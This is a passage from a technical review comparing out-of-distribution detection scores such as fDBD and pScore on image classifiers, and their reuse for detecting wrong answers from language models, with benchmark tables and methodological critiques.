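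The ViTs differ from VGG-13 in architecture and pretraining as well as in collapse, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of collapse. Pretraining alone could favour residual scores. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier suggest that a pretrained network already has directions for many kinds of object, and that fine-tuning on a few classes only redraws the boundaries between those classes. An OOD image can produce a feature with a component along one of the older directions, which the ID classes hardly use. A residual score measures that component directly, whereas in fDBD and pScore it only increases the deviation.

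An experiment on the VGG-13 networks fits this account. Before computing each score, Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier removed the part of the feature outside the main training subspace. This improved fDBD, CTM and NNGuide in 70–80% of comparisons. On these networks, the discarded part seems to add more noise than signal to fDBD. The modified version is less simple than the original fDBD because it needs a fitted subspace and a rule for its size.

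Two of the paper's conclusions about fDBD appear to conflict. The paper concludes that scores based on boundaries or class prototypes become stronger as a network collapses and its class means align with its weights. But the coefficients of its predictive model link fDBD and NCI to networks whose class means differ from their weights.

Both conclusions can be true because they cover different ranges of alignment. The coefficients come from VGG-13 networks, where even the least aligned group, trained on CIFAR-100, has an overall cosine of 0.94 between means and weights. The ViTs are far less aligned, with cosines of 0.37–0.57. fDBD may therefore do best, relative to other scores, on networks that are well aligned but not almost perfectly aligned, which would contradict any general rule that more collapse favours fDBD. The evidence that fDBD does best in this middle range comes largely from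 CIFAR-100, which differs from the other ID datasets in more than alignment.

Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier's explanation for the CIFAR-100 result does not match the version of CTM they tested. They argue that fDBD measures the distance to the real decision boundary, while CTM measures closeness to a class mean that may be in the wrong place. However, their CTM uses the weight vectors, not the class means. With ETF weights, fDBD depends on the same dot product as CTM, w_a·h. Self-duality appears in neither formula, so it cannot directly explain why one score beats the other.

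Centring is a more likely explanation, because fDBD and pScore measure features from μ, while CTM measures them from the origin. The choice of reference point makes no difference to the ranking of ID features in a fully collapsed network without biases. In a less collapsed network, μ can favour some classes over others, and centring can correct for that. This would explain why the model groups fDBD with NCI and gives CTM the opposite association. Testing CTM on centred features would show whether centring is the cause.

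Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier also argue that Energy stops being the best score on far shifts because some OOD features are unusually long. The change in ranking is consistent with this explanation, but they do not report feature lengths, and other studies find that OOD features tend to be short.

One of the paper's measurements of collapse also seems to be wrong. It is the average gap between the cosines of the centred class means and the ideal value of −1/(C − 1). Centred means of balanced classes sum to zero, so if their lengths are nearly equal, their average cosine must be close to the ideal. In that case, the average gap cannot be much larger than the standard deviation of the cosines. For VGG-13 on CIFAR-10, the paper reports a standard deviation of 0.065 but a gap of 0.245. The apparent error undermines the paper's explanation of why NNGuide does well on CIFAR-10, which relies on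 the classes being unevenly spread, but it does not affect the self-duality figures.

### Choosing a detector from collapse measurements

Even without a clear cause, measurements of collapse could help users choose a detector. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier fitted their model to the VGG-13 networks and used it to choose a shortlist for each of 56 ResNet-18 networks. The model needs no OOD data from the new network. They judged each shortlist by its regret, the gap in AUGRC between its best member and the best of all 22 scores:

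| Choice | Near | Mid | Far |
|---|---|---|---|
| CTM every time | 2.08 | 3.56 | 2.57 |
| Random shortlist of the same size | 1.46 | 1.38 | 1.43 |
| Shortlist from collapse measurements | 0.93 | 0.88 | 0.50 |

CTM had the lowest regret of any single score they tried. The alternatives were the scores that led most often, plus NCI and Mahalanobis++.

The model reduces regret by 55–80% compared with CTM, but a random shortlist would achieve more than half of this reduction. The shortlists contain about eight scores, and regret is measured only for the best of them. A user would still have to identify that score, which normally requires OOD data. Compared with a random shortlist, the model reduces regret by 36% on near and mid shifts and by 65% on far shifts.

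The method worked only on closely related convolutional networks. On 47 ImageNet models and on the fine-tuned ViTs, random shortlists did about as well as the method's. On networks pretrained without labels (self-supervised), the model failed on far shifts. Mahalanobis++ was the best score more often than any other on ImageNet, in 34% of cases, but it was rarely the best on the smaller datasets.

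Results on medical images also suggest that a ranking of scores from one benchmark may not hold on another. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier cite one medical benchmark in which no score beat softmax confidence across all sources of failure, and another, OpenMIBOOD, in which feature-based scores did best. They do not say how fDBD or NCI performed in either.

### Does fDBD need well-separated classes?

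Guo and colleagues, who propose a rival detector, base their claim that fDBD depends on class separation on its drop from CIFAR-10 to CIFAR-100. They measured the drop on a DenseNet and on a WideResNet, another convolutional network, with six OOD sets. Each cell gives average AUROC, then FPR95:

| Score | DenseNet, CIFAR-10 | DenseNet, CIFAR-100 | WideResNet, CIFAR-10 | WideResNet, CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
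| Energy | 94.65 / 26.20 | 81.17 / 68.44 | 91.86 / 33.74 | 79.83 / 71.95 |
| KNN | 96.79 / 16.16 | 87.56 / 42.30 | 93.68 / 33.56 | 86.34 / 48.32 |
| Mahalanobis | 85.90 / 47.64 | 77.56 / 58.08 | 90.88 / 47.58 | 79.35 / 59.63 |
| fDBD | 97.23 / 13.86 | 89.25 / 50.57 | 92.27 / 36.87 | 85.14 / 65.77 |

fDBD loses less AUROC than the other three scores on both networks, but its FPR95 rises by 37 points on the DenseNet and 29 on the WideResNet, compared with 26 and 15 for KNN. FPR95 depends on the lowest-scoring 5% of ID images. With 100 classes, many of them similar, more ID images probably lie close to several boundaries and get low fDBD scores. Accepting 95% of ID images then requires a lower threshold, which also accepts more OOD images.

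This also explains how fDBD can lead on CIFAR-100 in one study and deteriorate there in another. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier compare it with other scores on CIFAR-100, and those scores deteriorate too.

The ImageNet results of Guo and colleagues fit their argument less well. They describe ResNet-50 as having the less compact features, yet on that network fDBD had the highest AUROC of the existing detectors they tested. These are averages over six OOD sets:

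| Network | Energy | KNN | Mahalanobis | ViM | fDBD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 79.53 | 84.43 | 68.36 | 83.93 | 84.47 |
| ViT | 94.11 | 92.60 | 94.27 | 94.23 | 93.36 |
| Swin v2 | 80.07 | 85.08 | 87.86 | 86.77 | 86.57 |
| DeiT | 71.65 | 82.75 | 83.98 | 83.91 | 82.78 |

fDBD is level with KNN on ResNet-50 and DeiT and slightly ahead on the other two. ViM and Mahalanobis beat it on all three transformers, by between 0.2 and 1.3 points. The direction agrees with the leading groups on fine-tuned ViTs, but the gaps are small, so a user who chose fDBD for one of these transformers would have lost little. The new detector of Guo and colleagues beat fDBD on all four networks, by 3.0 points on ResNet-50 and 0.9 on the ViT.

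They also tested DINO, a self-supervised transformer, but left out fDBD because it requires a linear classifier. NCI has the same limitation.

### Different training recipes for the same network

Krumpl and colleagues separated the effect of training from that of architecture by running 21 detectors on 56 ImageNet networks that were all ResNet-50s. The networks differed in data augmentation, the use of contrastive or adversarial training, or the length of training. The detectors included fDBD but not NCI.

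Across the 56 networks, Scale had the best average rank, followed by GRAM, which uses statistics from many layers, and then NNGuide, ASH and fDBD. fDBD was also among the most stable detectors, with an average AUROC 2.2% lower across the recipes than on the standard network, compared with 1.7% lower for GRAM. ReAct and Scale varied much more, because newer recipes change the activation patterns they rely on. For detectors with adjustable settings, Krumpl and colleagues tuned those settings on a mix of ID and OOD images, which gave the detectors information that fDBD did not use.

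The type of OOD data explained 34% of the variation in AUROC, and the pairing of network and detector explained 21%, more than the network or the detector did alone. Average AUROC rose with network accuracy up to about 76%, the level of the standard network, and then fell slightly, so more accurate networks were not reliably better at OOD detection. Training recipes that blend images, such as MixUp and CutMix, compress the features and bring the largest logits of different images closer together, so ID and OOD images overlap more.

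These results make fDBD a reasonable choice for a ResNet-50 with an unfamiliar training recipe, but they mostly reflect easy shifts. Only two of the eight OOD sets were near-OOD, and the others included handwritten digits, pictures of clothing and synthetic images.

### Unseen classes that people mistook for known ones

fDBD did much worse on images that closely resemble a known class. Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues (2026), in *Fi-ImageNet-1k*, collected 655 such images from the ImageNet validation set itself. All had an ImageNet label, but that label was wrong and no other ImageNet class fitted either. One, for example, shows a Denison barb, a freshwater fish, with the label "electric ray". The team started from 2,597 images that an earlier relabelling project had not assigned to any class. They kept an image only if annotators could agree on what it showed and confirm that ImageNet had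 no class for it.

ID and OOD images in this test come from the same collection process, so a detector cannot rely on differences in photographic style. Rozumnyi and colleagues tested 21 detectors on eight networks, including fDBD but not NCI. The strongest group used Mahalanobis distances. The relative version of Mahalanobis++ subtracts the distance to a single Gaussian fitted to all classes together. Each cell gives AUROC, then FPR95:

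| Network | fDBD | Mahalanobis++ | Relative Mahalanobis++ |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 66.6 / 89.3 | 70.4 / 82.3 | 74.2 / 80.2 |
| Swin v2 | 70.0 / 82.6 | 77.0 / 76.5 | 77.9 / 75.6 |
| ConvNeXt-B | 72.6 / 78.9 | 79.9 / 70.7 | 80.3 / 69.2 |
| ConvNeXt V2-L | 75.8 / 79.5 | 83.1 / 68.2 | 82.7 / 67.8 |
| ViT-B/16 | 78.2 / 78.8 | 80.3 / 69.0 | 81.1 / 70.5 |
| DINOv2-g | 77.1 / 73.6 | 74.1 / 70.1 | 75.4 / 69.5 |
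| EVA02-L | 80.4 / 71.6 | 83.8 / 65.0 | 84.2 / 65.0 |
| DINOv3-7B | 74.5 / 82.1 | 76.3 / 74.8 | 80.6 / 64.4 |

Relative Mahalanobis++ has a lower FPR95 than fDBD on every network, by 4 to 18 points. fDBD has a higher AUROC only on DINOv2-g. With 655 images, the margin of error on a single FPR95 is at most 3.9 points, so chance is unlikely to explain such a consistent gap.

Energy also has a lower FPR95 than fDBD on all eight networks, averaging 73.3 compared with 79.6. Even plain softmax confidence has a lower average than fDBD, at 78.4. On AUROC, fDBD averages 74.4, slightly ahead of softmax confidence at 74.0 and Energy at 73.3. fDBD beats KNN on seven of the eight networks by either measure.

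fDBD's averaging over all boundaries may explain its weakness here. An unlisted fish that resembles a listed one is still far from the boundaries with hundreds of dogs, vehicles and tools, so its average distance stays high. Mahalanobis distances can instead pick up a small deviation from the listed fish, provided it lies in a direction where that class varies little. More than half of the 655 images show a close relative of the class on their original label, such as another breed or species.

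Even on a ResNet-50, fDBD ranked 15th of 21 detectors by AUROC on these 655 images. It was among the top five of 21 in the training-recipe study, where most of the OOD images differed clearly from ImageNet.

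## Applying the scores to wrong answers from language models

A language model writes text one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. At each step, its last linear layer turns a feature vector h into one logit for every token in the vocabulary, just as an image classifier's last layer does for its classes. In *From Out-of-Distribution Detection to Hallucination Detection*, a paper from the 2026 ICML conference, Litian Liu, Yao Qin and three colleagues treat each step as a classification with one class per token. This lets them apply fDBD and pScore to an existing language model without retraining it. (They call the second score NCI but leave out its length term.)

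Their detector works in four steps:

1. The model writes its answer, including any reasoning.
2. At each step, the detector computes fDBD or pScore for the token with the highest logit.
3. It averages the scores over the whole answer.
4. It flags the answer as probably wrong if the average is below a threshold.

### Wrong answers instead of unseen classes

An OOD image belongs to none of the classifier's classes, but every token of a wrong answer is in the model's vocabulary. Liu's team counts any incorrect answer as a hallucination, so an arithmetic error counts as much as an invented fact. They expect the scores to work because a model tends to be less certain when it is wrong.

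For images, the closest task to detecting wrong answers is detecting ID images that the network misclassifies. Softmax confidence and GEN led on that task in Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier's tests, while fDBD and NCI did not. Success at OOD detection is therefore only weak evidence that the scores will detect wrong answers.

The theory behind pScore does not apply to language models either. Neural collapse appears when a network classifies every training example correctly, but no model can always predict the next token, because the same opening words can continue in many ways. The weight vectors also cannot form an ETF, which needs at least C − 1 dimensions for C classes. Meta's Llama-3.2-3B has 128,256 classes, one for each token, but its feature vectors have only 3,072 dimensions. fDBD and pScore can therefore rank answers differently.

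Averaging over an answer can also hide a single uncertain step, even when that step is decisive in a calculation. If all the steps of a 35-token answer have the same score, halving the score of one step lowers the average by only 1.4%.

### A stand-in for the training mean

Both scores measure features relative to the training mean μ. A language model's training text is often private and usually too large to process again, so Liu's team replaces μ with the point where the logits vary least across the vocabulary. This point depends only on the last layer.

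Let W be the matrix whose rows are the weight vectors of the V tokens, and b the vector of biases. The matrix P = I − (1/V)**11**ᵀ, where **1** is a column of ones, subtracts the average logit from every logit. The task is then to find the h that minimises ‖P(Wh + b)‖₂². Setting the gradient to zero gives WᵀP(Wh + b) = 0, with the solution

h* = −(WᵀPW)⁺ WᵀP b.

The symbol ⁺ denotes the pseudo-inverse, which picks the shortest solution if there are several.

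If the biases are zero, h* is the origin. Llama-3.2-3B has no biases in its last layer, so centring changes nothing and pScore is the top logit divided by the feature length.

On CSQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge, this version had an AUROC of 66.07 with Llama-3.2-3B. When Liu's team instead estimated μ from the CSQA training questions, AUROC fell to 62.79. The origin was therefore a better choice than the mean of a small, specialised sample, though this comparison cannot be used to work out how close the origin is to the mean of the model's real training data.

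Dividing by the feature length may matter less here than in an image classifier, because current language models usually normalise the feature just before the last layer (Liu, Hou and colleagues, 2026, *Alleviating Hallucination in Reasoning Tasks with Training-Free Uncertainty-Guided Steering*). They divide it by its root mean square, then multiply each entry by a learned constant. If all these constants were equal, every feature would have the same length and pScore would rank answers exactly as the average maximum logit does. The constants differ, so the two scores are not identical, but maximum logit is still an obvious baseline. The hallucination paper includes neither maximum logit nor Energy, so it is unclear whether pScore improves on them.

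### Top-k fDBD

With Llama-3.2-3B, the full fDBD score averages 128,255 boundary distances at every step. Most of the tokens are rare words or symbols that would make no sense in the sentence. Liu's team argues that the distances to these tokens' boundaries are always large and dilute the more informative ones.

The large vocabulary also makes it impractical to store every weight distance in advance, as one can for an image classifier. The distances for about 8.2 billion pairs of tokens would take up 33 gigabytes in 32-bit format.

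*From Out-of-Distribution Detection to Hallucination Detection* therefore also tests a version that averages only over the k alternative tokens with the highest logits. These are the AUROCs on CSQA with Llama-3.2-3B:

| k | AUROC | Gain over using all tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 68.64 | 0.49 |
| 10 | 68.76 | 0.61 |
| 100 | 69.18 | 1.03 |
| 1,000 | 69.24 | 1.09 |
| 10,000 | 68.87 | 0.72 |
| 100,000 | 68.26 | 0.11 |
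| all | 68.15 | – |

On images, detection improved as the score averaged over more boundaries, and it was best with all of them. With language models, even a single alternative works better than all 128,255, although the best and worst settings differ by only 1.1 points. The two experiments differ slightly, because the image version chose the k nearest boundaries and this one chooses the k highest logits.

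Restricting the average brings back a hyperparameter, k. Liu's team chose k from the seven values in the table, using separate questions with known answers. For Llama-3.2-3B, they chose 1,000 on CSQA and 100 on two sets of mathematics questions, GSM8K and AQuA. For Qwen-2.5-7B, a model from Alibaba, they chose 100 on CSQA and AQuA, and all tokens on GSM8K.

Choosing k this way requires labelled answers, whereas Liu and Qin chose α for images using only noise. Small errors in k matter little, since changing it by up to 20% moved AUROC by at most 0.14 points with Llama-3.2-3B. A user without labelled answers can keep all the tokens, which lowered AUROC by at most 1.1 points in the main tests.

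### When the model does not choose the top token

Language models often pick the next token by sampling from their predicted probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is, and at 0 the model always picks the most probable token. At higher temperatures, fDBD and pScore may describe a token that the model did not write.

Liu's team ran Llama-3.2-3B on CSQA five times at each of four temperatures, using all tokens for fDBD. They compared the scores with perplexity, which is the exponential of the average negative log-probability of the written tokens. A high perplexity suggests a wrong answer. The table gives average AUROC:

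| Temperature | Perplexity | pScore | fDBD |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 63.49 | 67.07 | 69.30 |
| 0.5 | 62.08 | 66.04 | 68.19 |
| 0.8 | 63.45 | 67.53 | 69.12 |
| 1.0 | 62.68 | 67.93 | 69.19 |

Both scores remain ahead. Liu's team suggests that an unlikely token soon leads the model into uncertain states, which the scores then detect. When the team computed pScore with the weight vector of the token the model actually wrote, AUROC changed by at most 0.23 points.

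A simpler explanation for this small change is that the model usually writes the top token anyway. In tests with the smaller Llama-3.2-1B, Liu and colleagues found that sampling selected the top token in 96.3% of steps at temperature 0.2 and 77.6% at temperature 1.0. The result at 1.0 is the more demanding test because more than a fifth of the tokens were probably not the top choice.

### Results on reasoning questions

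The main experiments use 1,221 questions from CSQA, 1,319 school mathematics problems from GSM8K and 254 multiple-choice algebra problems from AQuA. One CSQA question asks where a revolving door also serves as a security measure, and the correct choice is a bank. The prompt contains worked examples that give the reasoning before the answer. A program extracts the model's final answer and compares it with the correct one.

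Three of the baselines need several answers to the same question. Lexical similarity compares their wording, SelfCheckGPT looks for contradictions between them, and semantic entropy groups them by meaning and measures how widely they spread over the groups. Liu's team generated three answers per question for these methods, at temperature 0.5. The other methods score a single answer written at temperature 0. P(True) asks the model whether its own answer is true. The table gives AUROC:

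| Method | Llama: CSQA | Llama: GSM8K | Llama: AQuA | Qwen: CSQA | Qwen: GSM8K | Qwen: AQuA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 63.23 | 69.63 | 72.85 | 61.94 | 71.54 | 71.66 |
| Length-normalised probability | 61.51 | 70.68 | 68.98 | 65.19 | 73.01 | 74.17 |
| Maximum softmax probability | 66.01 | 73.90 | 66.02 | 49.90 | 50.00 | 50.83 |
| P(True) | 47.73 | 51.02 | 39.38 | 68.01 | 70.31 | 72.86 |
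| Lexical similarity | 62.94 | 73.66 | 71.48 | 60.57 | 72.02 | 72.62 |
| SelfCheckGPT | 64.18 | 74.29 | 66.01 | 60.18 | 76.22 | 70.90 |
| Semantic entropy | 60.61 | 64.40 | 64.71 | 59.10 | 66.83 | 69.62 |
| pScore | 66.07 | 76.32 | 74.41 | 71.60 | 75.83 | 78.19 |
| fDBD, all tokens | 68.15 | 75.59 | 75.80 | 71.50 | 77.19 | 77.08 |
| fDBD, chosen k | 69.24 | 76.36 | 76.20 | 72.47 | 77.19 | 78.22 |

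fDBD with all tokens beats the best baseline in every column, by between 1.0 and 3.5 points. That baseline is often a different one, so the advantage over any single method is larger. Over perplexity it averages 5.7 points. pScore averages half a point less than fDBD, and SelfCheckGPT beats it on GSM8K with Qwen.

The paper gives no margins of error for these results. AQuA has 254 questions, so the margin on an AUROC near 75 is about six points, and the differences on that dataset could be partly due to chance. The consistency across all six columns is stronger evidence than the result in any single column.

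Maximum softmax probability is not a useful comparison on Qwen because its AUROC there is exactly 50.00. A detector that gives every answer the same score gets this AUROC, so the values may have saturated near 1.

Saturation may also help explain why fDBD beats perplexity. If the top token leads its only serious rival by 7 logits, its probability is already 0.999. Doubling the lead to 14 barely changes the probability but doubles the boundary distance. fDBD can therefore distinguish degrees of certainty that are almost equal in perplexity. The result for k = 1 fits this explanation, since that version uses just one rival token and scores 5.4 points above perplexity. But that version also divides by the weight distance and the feature length, so the experiment does not isolate the cause.

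In absolute terms, the scores are only modestly good at detecting wrong answers. If the scores of right and wrong answers follow two bell curves of equal width, then at an AUROC of 70, a threshold that accepts 95% of right answers also accepts about 82% of wrong ones. Such a score can help people decide which answers to check first, but it is not reliable enough to establish that an answer is correct.

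### Cost and stronger competitors

Both scores add little delay. On an A100 graphics processor, Llama-3.2-3B took 31.94 milliseconds per token without a detector, 32.54 with pScore and 32.71 with top-1,000 fDBD. Methods that compare several answers must generate each one, which takes far more computation.

SelfCheckGPT barely improved with more generated answers in the only test of this, which used AQuA and Llama-3.2-3B. Its AUROC was 66.01 with three answers and 66.52 with ten. Liu's team did not repeat the test for semantic entropy or lexical similarity, or at a higher temperature.

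*OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026) compared 16 detectors on 17 datasets, using five sampled answers at temperature 1.0. Averaged over GSM8K and another mathematics dataset, SelfCheckGPT scored 76.6 with Llama-3.2-3B, ten points above perplexity. In the hallucination paper, its lead over perplexity on GSM8K was 4.7 points. The two studies used different prompts and labelling methods, but the comparison suggests that a better sampling setup could remove fDBD's narrow lead over SelfCheckGPT on mathematics.

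Detectors trained on a model's internal features can do better still. One of them, MIND, reached 79.0 on the same mathematics problems. Li and colleagues found that the best kind of detector depended on the task and the language model, but they did not test fDBD or NCI.

### Other models and kinds of question

The appendices of *From Out-of-Distribution Detection to Hallucination Detection* test the scores on more models and compare them only with methods that need a single answer. With Qwen-3-32B, fDBD scored 65.68 on CSQA, 80.60 on GSM8K and 65.37 on AQuA. Perplexity scored 58.44, 76.86 and 53.89 on the same datasets, and its GSM8K result was higher than pScore's 75.75.

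On CSQA, fDBD's AUROC rose from 58.94 with the smallest Qwen-3 model (0.6 billion parameters) to 66.93 with the 8-billion-parameter model. fDBD also beat the single-answer baselines on Mistral-7B, on a version of Llama-3.2-3B without instruction training, and on a Qwen-3 model that activates only some of its parameters for each token. Its advantage over these baselines therefore extends to more than one model family, but its AUROC varies considerably.

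Liu and colleagues report weaker results for a simplified pScore, the squared top logit divided by the squared feature length. With Llama-3.2-1B, it scored 74.9 on GSM8K but only 50.3 on AQuA and 52.3 on StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions that require several facts. With Qwen-2.5-3B, it scored 76.5 on AQuA, so the score can be useless for one model on questions where it works well for another.

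TruthfulQA consists of open-ended questions that invite common misconceptions. With Llama-3.2-3B, pScore reached 68.17 and fDBD 67.83, compared with 63.78 for perplexity. Another language model judged whether each answer was correct, so its errors affect all the figures.

Liu's team acknowledges, without giving figures, that the advantage can shrink on TriviaQA, where both right and wrong answers are often only a few tokens long. Short answers leave few steps to average and lack the reasoning in which uncertainty might show.

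### Answer length, changes of task and confident errors

Wrong answers are often longer than right ones, so a detector that partly measures length can appear to recognise errors. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) found that length alone often matches more complex detectors. *U-Space* (Braun, Loose and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect on three recent reasoning models and four benchmarks. Length alone had an AUROC of 68.6, which fell to 52.4 among answers of similar length. The AUROC of several uncertainty scores also fell, one by 9.4 points.

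The hallucination paper has no such control, and Braun and colleagues did not test fDBD or NCI. The effect on these two scores might be small, since both are averages over an answer, and two other averages, mean token entropy and mean negative log-probability, lost only about 1.5 points in the *U-Space* tests. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) also found that longer answers contained more hallucinations, but that the uncertainty scores did not consistently depend on length.

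A change of task may be a more serious problem. *What do Geometric Hallucination Detection Metrics Actually Measure?* (Yeats, Buckheit et al., 2025) studied three other geometric measures on questions about multiplication, historical dates and counting words. One of them, the attention score, measures how much each token attends to itself. For large factual errors, it had AUROCs of 86, 75 and 65 on the separate tasks, but only 60 when the tasks were mixed. Its typical value differed so much between tasks that a right answer to one kind of question could score about the same as a wrong answer to another.

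Yeats and colleagues reduced the problem by comparing each answer's score with the scores of slightly altered answers. For small errors on mixed tasks, this raised the attention score's AUROC from 55 to 89, but it required several extra passes through the model. They did not test fDBD or NCI. Liu's team evaluated each dataset separately, so nobody has shown that one threshold for either score works across tasks. A score averaged over steps probably depends on the task, because some kinds of text contain more predictable tokens than others.

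Some factual errors are hard to detect from the text alone. In *A Geometric Taxonomy of Hallucination in LLMs*, Marín (2026) used a separate model to turn questions and answers into vectors, then tried to tell true answers from false ones by the direction from the question's vector to the answer's. On TruthfulQA the AUROC was 53.5, close to chance, because the true and false answers share much of their wording. For example, "Sydney" and "Canberra" are similar replies to a question about Australia's capital. Marín did not test fDBD or NCI, which use the answering model's own features and so can detect its uncertainty between two similar replies.

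fDBD and pScore have no signal of an error when the model is certain of a wrong answer. *Lowest Span Confidence* (2026) reports that detectors relying only on confidence miss most high-confidence errors, and the two scores probably share this weakness. The same weakness limits a newer use of pScore, in which Liu and colleagues adjust a model's internal features during generation to raise the score. With Llama-3.2-1B, this increased the share of correct answers by 14.4 percentage points among the least confident 5% of answers, but by only 2.6 points overall. Liu and colleagues warn that the adjustment can reinforce an answer that is confidently wrong.
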